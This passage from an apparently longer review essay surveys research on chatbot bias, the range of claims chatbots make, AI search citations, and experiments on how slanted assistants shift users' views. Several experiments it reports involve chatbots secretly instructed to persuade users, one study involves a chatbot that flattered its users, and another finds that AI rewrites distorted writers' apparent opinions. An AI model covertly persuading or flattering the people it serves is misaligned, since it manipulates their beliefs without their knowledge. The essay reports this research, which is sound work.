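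The programming and place audits infer the link to training data. Twist and colleagues did not have the models' training data and offer several possible causes. Kerche and colleagues describe their explanations as interpretations they have not tested statistically. Retellings can omit that caution. Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026) reported that the city often ranked high and presented this as a sign of how much Silicon Valley material the training data contains. San Francisco's income, its technology companies or raters' preferences could also contribute to a high rank.

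In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement between models' preferences than we would expect if those preferences came only from similar web text. They asked nine open models to assign probabilities to flight destinations, restaurants and products for various invented people. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, but the models differed widely from one another. For flights, switching between sizes of Llama changed the answers more than changing the traveler or the season did within one model. Fewer than 13 percent of the comparisons between Llama models produced the same top five destinations, though this is a strict test that counts four matches out of five as disagreement.

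Models can recommend different restaurants and still leave out the same ones, as the restaurant audit found. For example, two models choosing from a list of 100 restaurants could both leave out the same 20 but disagree about the best ten. A user who asks a second chatbot may therefore get different suggestions, but some restaurants will be missing from both.

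## The range of claims in chatbots and in web search

Most answers are paragraphs, which are harder to check for omissions than a list of restaurants. Two paragraphs on the French Revolution can share hardly a sentence and still make the same few points, so researchers have to count the claims in such answers to compare their range. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) did this for 27 models and for the web pages that Google finds on the same topics. They call the variety of claims about the world in a set of answers its epistemic diversity.

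### Counting claims by meaning

About 30 of the study's 155 topics are general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons. The rest, such as Nelson Mandela and the Berlin Wall, are people and events from 12 countries. The researchers inserted each topic into 200 English requests, such as "write me an essay about [topic]". Every model answered every request twice, once from memory and once with passages from web pages, for a total of 1.7 million answers.

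A language model then split the answers into 70 million claims, and another program grouped the claims that implied each other. Grouping by similarity would not have been enough, because a common measure of similarity gives "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its denial a score of 0.94 out of 1.

The score for each set of claims is its Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species:

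D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. The expression in parentheses is the entropy, and taking its exponential turns it into a number of claims. Four equally common claims have an entropy of ln 4 and a score of 4, and doubling the number of equally common claims doubles the score. If one claim accounts for 85 percent and three others for 5 percent each, the entropy is 0.59 and the score is about 1.8, so the set has slightly less range than two equally common claims.

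Comparing equal numbers of answers would understate the difference between a wide-ranging model and a narrow one, because the wide-ranging model keeps producing new claims long after the narrow one has started repeating itself. The researchers therefore used the number of claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate how much of each model's full range they had sampled, then cut the larger samples until all the models' samples were equally complete. The sample of Google pages was less complete, so its score is probably too low.

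### Wider than before, but narrower than Google's results

GPT-5 had the highest average score of any model, at 2,621. The top 40 Google results scored 18.7 percent higher, at 3,110. Newer versions of Llama, Gemma and OpenAI's models generally scored higher than older ones, with the largest gains at Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Qwen models did not improve. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so current models may have narrowed or closed the gap.

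The evidence for growth in variety depends on the method. When Wright and colleagues measured the average similarity between whole answers, as some earlier studies had, most of the growth disappeared, along with the effects of model size and retrieval. Google's results were still more varied than the models' answers. The researchers consider this measure too coarse, and the Shannon example supports their view.

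The comparison with Google is also a poor measure of what one person sees. The score of 3,110 combines the claims on 40 pages, and few people look past the first ten results. Search offers a wider range to someone who reads many pages, or to a population whose members read different ones, but someone who reads only the top result might learn less than someone who asks a chatbot.

Larger models had a narrower range of claims. Medium-sized models scored about 910 points, while small ones scored 219 points higher and large ones 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same claims. Another possible reason is that the method also counts false claims. A small model that gives five different dates for a battle would get a higher score, even though at least four of the dates are wrong. Errors might also explain why the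 models' claims from memory were more varied for Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil than for most other countries. The researchers agree that diversity needs to be weighed alongside accuracy, but they did not measure accuracy.

### Retrieval helps some countries more than others

Giving the models passages from the top 20 Google results raised their scores by about 657 points, from an average of 940. Topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than those from the other countries. The gain was larger where Google's results were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73. The researchers searched from the United States, so they may have missed pages that someone in Addis Ababa would find on Ethiopian history.

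For eight countries, the study also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models covered a significantly wider range of the claims in the English articles for five of the countries, and they did not favor the local-language articles for any. All the requests were in English, which may account for part of the difference. The result applies most clearly to foreigners who ask in English about a country's history and mostly get the version that English speakers have written.

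Retrieval can widen the range of answers only while the web stays varied, and models now write some of the web's text. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, trained small models on their own output for ten rounds. Over the ten rounds as a whole, four models trained on separate portions of the text did better than a single model trained on all of it.

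### Einstein again

In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found much narrower answers. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to name or write about a well-known physicist, chemist, composer, poet, computer scientist or woman philosopher. Each model answered each request 100 times. Together, the models named between 2 and 24 percent of the people on Wikipedia's list for each profession. For the physicist, they most often chose Einstein. When the researchers asked ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, the models kept giving Euclid's, although mathematicians have published at least 200.

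This study measures coverage, the share of all valid answers that a model gives. Coverage requires a list of valid answers, so false answers can't raise it, but it ignores how often each answer appears. Hill-Shannon diversity accounts for frequency and doesn't require a list, but false answers can raise it.

The studies also differ in who chooses the subject. Wright and colleagues named a person or event and counted the claims the models made about it, while Kirsten and colleagues let the model choose. A model can make hundreds of different claims about Einstein and still pick him almost every time someone asks for a physicist. The test by Kirsten and colleagues is closer to an underspecified question, such as a legal question that doesn't name a country, where the model has to choose a country before it can answer.

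Coverage was low partly because the researchers requested well-known people, while Wikipedia's lists include many physicists whom few readers would recognize. A fairer test is whether the models could name more people when prompted differently. Ten ordinary answers to the same request contained only 1.9 to 4 different valid names on average, depending on the model. Every model gave more names when the researchers ruled out earlier ones, asked for someone different, or requested ten answers at once. As with verbalized sampling, the models could produce alternatives that their default answers rarely included.

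However, more than a fifth of the repeated requests produced no new valid name, usually because the model named someone the researchers had already ruled out. With Qwen 2.5, a small older model, 71 percent of the names were invalid, including Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher.

### What live search replaces

A chatbot that can search the web still relies on its training text when it answers without searching. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with those of five AI search systems on 4,706 queries. One of the systems, a version of GPT-4o with optional search, usually answered without searching. When asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death soon after he died, it answered that he was alive.

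Searching can introduce a different kind of error. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked Google who had won a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua hours before it took place. The AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, named Paul as the winner. The only cited source that supported this was a Facebook post by a satirical sports account.

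A system with search can still assume the wrong country, as the *WildSEEK* audit also found. In the 2025 comparison, the AI Overview was asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories and made one mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia.

Across all queries, the AI systems covered about as many topics as the first page of Google results. They covered fewer on the queries where the systems agreed least, many of which were ambiguous or incomplete, such as "when did Queen Elizabeth". On these low-agreement queries, ordinary results covered a median of 67 percent of the topics, compared with 55 percent for AI Overviews. A single answer tends to address only one interpretation of a question, while ten links can address several. On yes-or-no questions, the top ten results all supported the same answer only 16 percent of the time, while 74 percent of the AI answers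 were a plain yes or no. Ten pages have more chances to disagree than one answer does, but someone who reads only the answer still doesn't see the disagreement.

News is a good test of how much the retrieved pages matter, because today's events cannot be in the training text. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC stories in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The chatbots got 88 percent right. On the questions from the American and Canadian service, turning off search lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.

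The researchers sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 71.5 percent of them, the chatbot had found nothing useful or had found a page on the same subject with different details. It had overruled the evidence it found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs in only 8.2 percent. So for recent facts, the pages a chatbot finds largely determine its answer, though its training still influences its search terms. For older or more disputed subjects, its training may have more influence on how it interprets those pages.

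All six chatbots scored lowest in Hindi, averaging 79 percent compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots took their answer from English sources, which put the figure at 10 to 12 percent. The test counted this as an error because it used the BBC story as the standard, so some of the errors are disagreements between sources.

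Suzgun and colleagues see a bias towards English sources, since the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any single Hindi outlet when answering Hindi questions. But English Wikipedia received only 3.1 percent of those citations, and Hindi outlets combined may have received far more. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, which could have brought up more English pages than a user in Delhi would get. BBC Hindi ran more local stories, which were harder for the chatbots in every language.

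### Which pages the chatbots cite

Search introduces some priorities that have nothing to do with relevance. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers in the news test, while Claude never did. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers not to access its site and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore this, so a chatbot whose developer complies will cite it less. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters and the *New York Times*, in answers to 11,500 queries. All 21 block the crawler that Google uses for Gemini.

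On average, Google's AI Overview and its ordinary results for the same query shared only 18 percent of their combined sources. Ordinary search engines also differ from each other, and Google's results overlapped even less with Bing's. The AI systems relied less on popular websites than ordinary search did. The first source came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 53 percent of queries in ordinary search, 40 percent in AI Overviews and 33 percent in Gemini. Both AI systems also cited government and educational institutions less often and Google's own sites, such as YouTube, more often. Retrieval can therefore weaken one kind of popularity bias while adding a preference for the search company's own sites.

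It is unclear whether the less popular sources are less credible. For questions about American politicians, 11.4 percent of the rated sources in AI Overviews had questionable credibility, compared with 10.6 percent in ordinary results. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which used a broader set of queries and different ratings, found that the sites in AI Overviews were more credible than those on the first page of results. AI systems and Google also share more sources on some subjects than on others. For comparison requests, *Navigating the Shift* (2026) reports more overlap for niche products and brands than for popular ones, probably because fewer sites discuss them.

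AI systems seem to concentrate their news citations on fewer outlets than readers concentrate their visits on. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, measured concentration by summing the squares of each outlet's share, which gives the probability that two random citations go to the same outlet. In the median country, citations were between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Gemini) as concentrated as visits to the same outlets. Some of this concentration is unavoidable because an AI answer has room for only a few sources.

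Studies differ on which system draws on the narrowest range of sources. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the top 20 outlets received 67.3 percent of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9 percent for Google's models and 28.5 percent for Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8 percent of the news citations from OpenAI's models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also ranks ChatGPT as the most concentrated of four systems, on questions about politics, health and the environment.

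Retrieval can also bring back a slant that resembles one in the training text. Carragher and Carley looked at citations of a country's own outlets by users in that country. State-controlled media received 16.7 percent of these citations when the question was in the national language and 6.0 percent when it was in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference, and the researchers warn that it is based on limited data.

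### Summaries that tone down the news

Chatbots can change the slant of what they read. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, center and right. They had Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet summarize every article, then rated the articles and summaries with language models and other classifiers.

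The summaries were less slanted than the articles for 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones, and 95 percent of neutral articles kept a neutral summary. In a typical browser, about 1,650 articles became more neutral when summarized and about 440 gained a slant. Summaries reduced anger for 56 percent of the articles that expressed it and added it for 2 percent of those that didn't. For fear, the figures were 21 percent and 12 percent. On average, the articles supported 83 percent of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5 percent. The rest contained something that wasn't in the article, often accurate background.

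These results suggest that AI systems do not always amplify the slant of web text. One reason may be that a summary has fewer sentences in which a slant could show. Post-training may also teach models to write in a neutral tone, whatever the slant of their sources. But when Grossman and colleagues asked debate questions, such as whether to include robots in the military, a third of the AI Overviews began by taking a side.

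The browsers also toned down articles unevenly. They softened 41 percent of articles favorable to Republicans but only 23 percent of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 35 and 33 percent. Edge made 53 percent of right-leaning articles more neutral and 34 percent of left-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may express their positions in different ways. For example, a summary can drop a writer's praise more easily than criticism that consists of reported facts.

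In this test, the researchers chose the article in advance, so the browser did not influence which story or outlet the reader saw. A neutral summary also keeps much of the article's framing. For example, a summary of an article on benefit fraud may drop the angry adjectives but will still be about fraud. Anger can show how serious the writer thinks a problem is, and some readers would want to know that.

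### Why a wider range can be less relevant

A chatbot can score high on range and still give useless answers. Suppose 100 people in Germany ask a chatbot the same question about unemployment insurance, and each answer describes the rules of one country, with 20 countries, including Germany, appearing equally often. If each country's rules count as one claim, the answers have a Hill-Shannon diversity of 20, but only five people get the rules that apply to them. If the chatbot gave everyone the German rules, the diversity would be 1 and all 100 people would get the right answer.

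The score describes a pool of answers, but each user usually gets only one. It can also be equally high whether answers vary with users' circumstances or at random. If the 100 people were spread evenly over 20 countries, a chatbot that knew where each person lived could give everyone the right rules and score 20. A chatbot that picked countries at random would get about the same score but be right about 5 percent of the time.

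For some questions, covering a wide range is part of what makes an answer relevant. A student who asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes may learn more from three proofs than from one, and a voter who wants to know whether benefits are too generous needs to hear more than one side. But the engineer in Munich needs a single registration deadline, and a longer list of countries would make it harder to find.

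## Experiments on people who use biased answers

The engineer in Munich could lose a week of benefits by following an American answer, but the effect of a slanted answer about politics or culture is less obvious. To measure it, researchers randomly give people different versions of a model, or no model at all, and compare what they write, believe or choose. In most of these experiments, the researchers added the slant with hidden instructions. The results show what a strong slant can do, but the slant that a chatbot inherits from web text may be weaker or of a different kind.

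### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. A hidden prompt slanted the suggestions either for or against social media. The task took about six minutes.

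Writing with the assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence supported the assistant's position, and the average opinion in the posts moved by 0.5 standard deviations. In a survey right after the task, 45 percent of those whose assistant was favorable to social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The survey answers moved by only about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, so some people probably accepted sentences they did not fully believe. Convenience doesn't fully explain the shift in the posts, because those that took four to six minutes to write still moved by 0.34 standard deviations.

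Few people noticed the slant. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10 percent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed.

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the slant strong, and 86 percent of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. They also chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, later worked with another team on more contested questions, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be able to vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the team ran two experiments with more than 2,500 people. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who did not. Even people who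 accepted none of the suggestions moved, so reading them may be enough to change someone's view.

### Political opinions and budgets

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested conversations instead of writing suggestions. The researchers recruited 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats. Each person talked with a version of GPT-3.5 that had hidden instructions to be either liberal or conservative, or with a neutral version. The conversations averaged five exchanges, and the researchers measured opinions immediately before and after.

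Each person did two tasks in random order. In one, they asked a chatbot about obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to leave. Most used the chatbot like a search engine and began by asking what the policy was. When Democrats asked about a policy that conservatives usually support, their odds of moving further towards it were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative version of the chatbot as with the neutral version.

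In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They drafted a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and submitted a final version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot leaned towards the other party.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
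| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the changes in the first row were statistically significant for education and veterans, and those in the second row were significant for education and public safety. Almost half of the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion. People may do this more readily when running an imaginary city than when deciding how to vote.

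The three versions used similar persuasive techniques but framed the budget differently. The conservative one, for example, put more emphasis on security, and the liberal one on fairness and equality. Entman described this kind of selection, but the experiment did not vary framing separately, so it can't show how much of the change framing caused.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested the effect of framing by showing 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated topics. Each page had an AI summary that emphasized benefits, one that emphasized health harms, or no summary. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position than people who saw none did.

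### Whether warnings help

Many people don't notice a slant, and warning them may not help. Naaman's team tried a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, and Science News reports that people remained easy to influence. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54 percent of those with a slanted chatbot recognized that it was biased, but they seemed to be swayed as much as those who didn't. The sample was small, though, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

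A warning about persuasion worked better than one about mistakes. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with models instructed to change their minds on political questions. Before the conversation, some read that a model can be instructed to persuade and may emphasize one side of an issue. This warning reduced the change in attitudes by an average of 48 percent. Telling people which side the model would argue made no clear further difference.

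The reduction looks smaller if we average points instead of percentages. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and warnings lowered that change by about 2 points, or about a quarter. Some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because the models usually argued against a person's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time anyway.

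*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a larger effect from notices shown during the conversation that pointed out manipulation. People who saw them moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people who did not. But in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels on a chatbot that flattered its users did not change how much its advice influenced them, although detailed labels did change how they saw the chatbot.

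The two successful warnings revealed that a chatbot was trying to persuade people. When a slant comes from web text, there may be no attempt at persuasion to reveal. Users also can't learn from a warning what a selective answer left out.

### Chatbots compared with web search

People who don't ask a chatbot often search the web instead, so search is a more realistic comparison than no help at all. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. About half used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and the rest used a search engine. Everyone rated true and false statements on all four topics before and after the research.

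People who researched topics with a chatbot and people who used a search engine both became better at telling true statements from false ones on those topics. In a statistical model, the gain from research was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. Research took an average of 18 minutes with a chatbot and 20 with a search engine. In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to persuade or flatter users made no clear difference to their beliefs.

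These results are good evidence against the fear that ordinary chatbots spread a lot of political misinformation, but weaker evidence that chatbots and search are equally good. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 as negligible, but the plausible range for the actual difference was −0.09 to 0.13. The study therefore found no sign of a difference but did not rule out one larger than 0.05 in either direction.

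Comparing chatbots with search engines also can't reveal a slant that chatbots share with the web. Researching the topics made people agree more with progressive views, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. This may be because the facts on these topics favor progressive positions, or because both sources lean the same way.

### Slant that nobody asked for

In a few experiments, researchers did not steer the model's answers. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English, three about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and one requesting leave from work. About half wrote alone, and the rest received short suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell the model to favor any culture. In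 a preliminary check, it defaulted to Western suggestions whether or not they told it to give American ones.

The first food the model suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most of them ignored these suggestions. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose Christmas, as did 5 of the 36 who had them. A smaller share of those with suggestions wrote about an Indian public figure (16 of 36, compared with 13 of 24), but these groups are too small to distinguish an effect from chance.

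The suggestions had a clearer effect on how people described their own culture. One person who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honoring cows. Another, who had suggestions, described lights, sweets, gifts and family gatherings. When writing about biryani, a participant without suggestions mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices".

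Indian and American essays also became more alike, with their average similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 is the maximum. The statistical test probably overstates how certain this is, because it treated 2,784 pairs of essays written without suggestions as independent even though they came from only 53 people.

Western bias may not be the only cause. Suggestions of ten words or fewer tend to be stock phrases, which could make anyone's writing more generic, and the Americans' essays also became more alike. Giving some participants an assistant with Indian defaults would help separate the two effects. Of these experiments, this one is still the closest to the problem of underspecified questions, because the model didn't know where the writer lived and suggested Western examples, although it adapted once the text contained Indian details.

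A model's default slant can also affect opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) compared summaries by GPT-4o with those from Wikipedia. According to the press release *AI biases can influence people’s perception of history* (2026), 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. In AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, Daniel Karell explains that the chatbot's account could influence opinions even when it was accurate and nobody had told the model to persuade. He calls the effects modest but thinks they could add up for people who often ask chatbots for facts.

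In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), American voters had five exchanges about politics with models that favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Among neutral voters, those whose model favored Biden more strongly tended to move further towards him. Causation could run in either direction, because voters who were warming to Biden may have written messages that drew more favorable replies.

Even the neutral chatbot in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues moved people from both parties towards policies that liberals usually support. The chatbot may have been slanted, or people may have liked these little-known policies once they learned what they were. A group that read a plain description would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

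A default slant can have sources other than web text. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write about political issues and then edit a version by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT until it reflected their view. Another 10,017 people rated the texts without knowing which involved AI. Writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales when they used AI. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet they preferred the AI version in 63 percent of cases and edited it in only 23 percent. In a second group of 669 writers, disclaimers about these distortions did not reliably change how often writers preferred or edited the AI version.

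In a further experiment with 7,996 people, the AI versions also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the human texts did. Röttger and colleagues think the most likely cause is post-training on human ratings, because raters may prefer answers that sound confident and well informed. When the researchers chose drafts that exaggerated the writer's position less, the distortion fell by more than half, but writers preferred the AI version in only 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent.

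### Testing inherited slant and omission

To isolate the effect of web text, researchers would need chatbots that differ only in their pretraining. Existing open models are not ideal, because Ceron and colleagues found similar political stances in corpora that did not overlap. Waight and colleagues' copies of Llama 2 would be more suitable, because they were trained on different Chinese news and then given the same post-training. Researchers could randomly assign people to a copy, let them ask their own questions, and measure their opinions immediately and weeks later.

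Such a study would have to be large. If inherited slant moved opinions by 0.1 standard deviations, half the effect Jakesch and colleagues found in their survey, the study would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift.

The effect of omission needs a different test, because none of the experiments above measured what happens when users never learn of an option that would have suited them. Luettgau and colleagues tested statements they had chosen in advance, so a chatbot could do well without mentioning the policy or party a user would have preferred. The Diwali essays lost details, but their writers presumably still knew how they celebrated the festival.

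Researchers could ask people to imagine that they are about to lose a job in Germany, and randomly vary whether the chatbot's first answer mentions the deadline for registering as a job seeker. They would then ask what each person would do and when. A third group would search the web instead, to show how many people find the deadline without a chatbot. Participants would need to be able to ask follow-up questions, since someone who asks about deadlines could learn about the one left out. Asking whether the answer seemed balanced would be of little use, because people can't notice that an answer leaves out an option they have never heard of.
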